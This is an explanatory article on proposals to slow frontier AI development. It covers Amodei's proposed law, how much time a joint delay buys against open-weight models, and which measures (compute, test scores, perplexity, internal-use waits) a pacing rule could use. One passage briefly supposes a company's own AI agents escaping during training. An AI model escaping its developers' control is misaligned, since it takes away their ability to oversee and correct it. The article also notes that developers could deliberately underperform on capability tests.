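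Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei instead wants a law that would let regulators block training, internal use or release if they considered the risk unacceptable. Developers could not use a much more capable model to help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the new law. In the two-developer example, his law would add a penalty for rushing, while OpenAI's approach relies on developers keeping an agreement.

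Some critics consider even this too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Thezvi asks whether he would still oppose a pause if every relevant developer joined, which would show whether he objects to any pause or only to a unilateral one.

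Anthropic delayed its next pre-training run by at least six weeks and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. It did not make the delay conditional on what rivals did, and Amodei described the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pauses show that a leading developer can slow part of its work alone for a few weeks, but they are weak evidence that one could do so for a year.

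### How much time could a joint delay buy?

Even if every developer of closed models joined a slowdown, others might not. Open-weight models are the hardest to include, because anyone can download and run them, and many of the best come from Chinese companies. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months.

That lag limits what a joint delay can achieve. If closed developers stop improving their models and open-weight developers continue at their usual pace, the open models catch up after four months. If the closed developers instead work at half speed, the open models take eight months to catch up, but the closed developers make four months' worth of progress in that time, so the delay is again only four months. Once the open models have caught up, further delay by closed developers no longer keeps the capability away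 from attackers.

A four-month delay would be a third as long as the shortest one Amodei hopes for. It would still help with repairing software, since Anthropic's partners found thousands of serious flaws in their first month with Mythos Preview.

The real limit could be longer. Some open-weight developers train their models on the outputs of closed ones, so holding back closed models would slow those developers too. Amodei also supports restricting exports of advanced chips to China and protecting against this kind of copying, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Both measures could widen the gap. But an average lag is a poor guide to any one dangerous skill, and open models may be much less than four months behind in some areas.

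The limit applies mainly to misuse. A delay meant to stop a company's own agents from escaping during training can keep benefiting the company after open models catch up, although other developers may then have similar accidents.

### What could a pacing rule measure?

Any agreement needs a measure that each developer can check without trusting the others. Release dates are the easiest to see, but a developer could follow a rule about them and still build far stronger models for internal use.

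Training computation is harder to hide, because large runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. In 2023, OpenAI proposed that an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency track both. But a limit on computation would not cover gains from better algorithms, and METR found that growth in computation did not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. Amodei prefers that this law base its limits on capability, although he gives no figures.

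Test scores measure capability more directly, but a limit on scores would give developers a reason to test badly. A company close to the limit could get a low score by making little effort to draw out the model's full abilities, unless independent testers did the scoring.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that limits rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity is better. Developers can't compare their figures directly, because their models may split text differently. If one model treats each word as a single piece and always gives the correct piece a probability of one in 16, its perplexity is 16. If another splits each word into two pieces and gives each correct piece a probability of one in four, its chance of predicting the whole word is also one in 16, but its perplexity is 4. Measuring every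 model per character on the same secret text would make the figures comparable.

Perplexity also misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki acknowledges, and this weakness is harder to fix. A model could become much better at solving problems without any change in the figure. Outsiders also cannot check the internal code that OpenAI uses to calculate its published figures.

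A rule about internal use would most directly address Amodei's main worry, that AI will speed up its own development. Anthropic's 14-day wait is an early version of such a rule and may get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait hopelessly short. He supposes it might take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level once AI is improving itself. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months, which is within or close to the year or two Amodei wants.

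Those totals assume that research stops during each wait. But staff could keep using the previous model, so the delay would be shorter. The rule would also have to add up small improvements, or a developer could avoid the longer wait by making only small ones.

Limits on internal use are also the hardest of these measures to verify. An outsider would need to know when a model finished training, who used it and for what. The exemption for safety work adds to the difficulty, because better tools for monitoring or testing a model can also help researchers improve it. Embedded evaluators could check the records, but thezvi notes that companies promised them full access and have not provided it.
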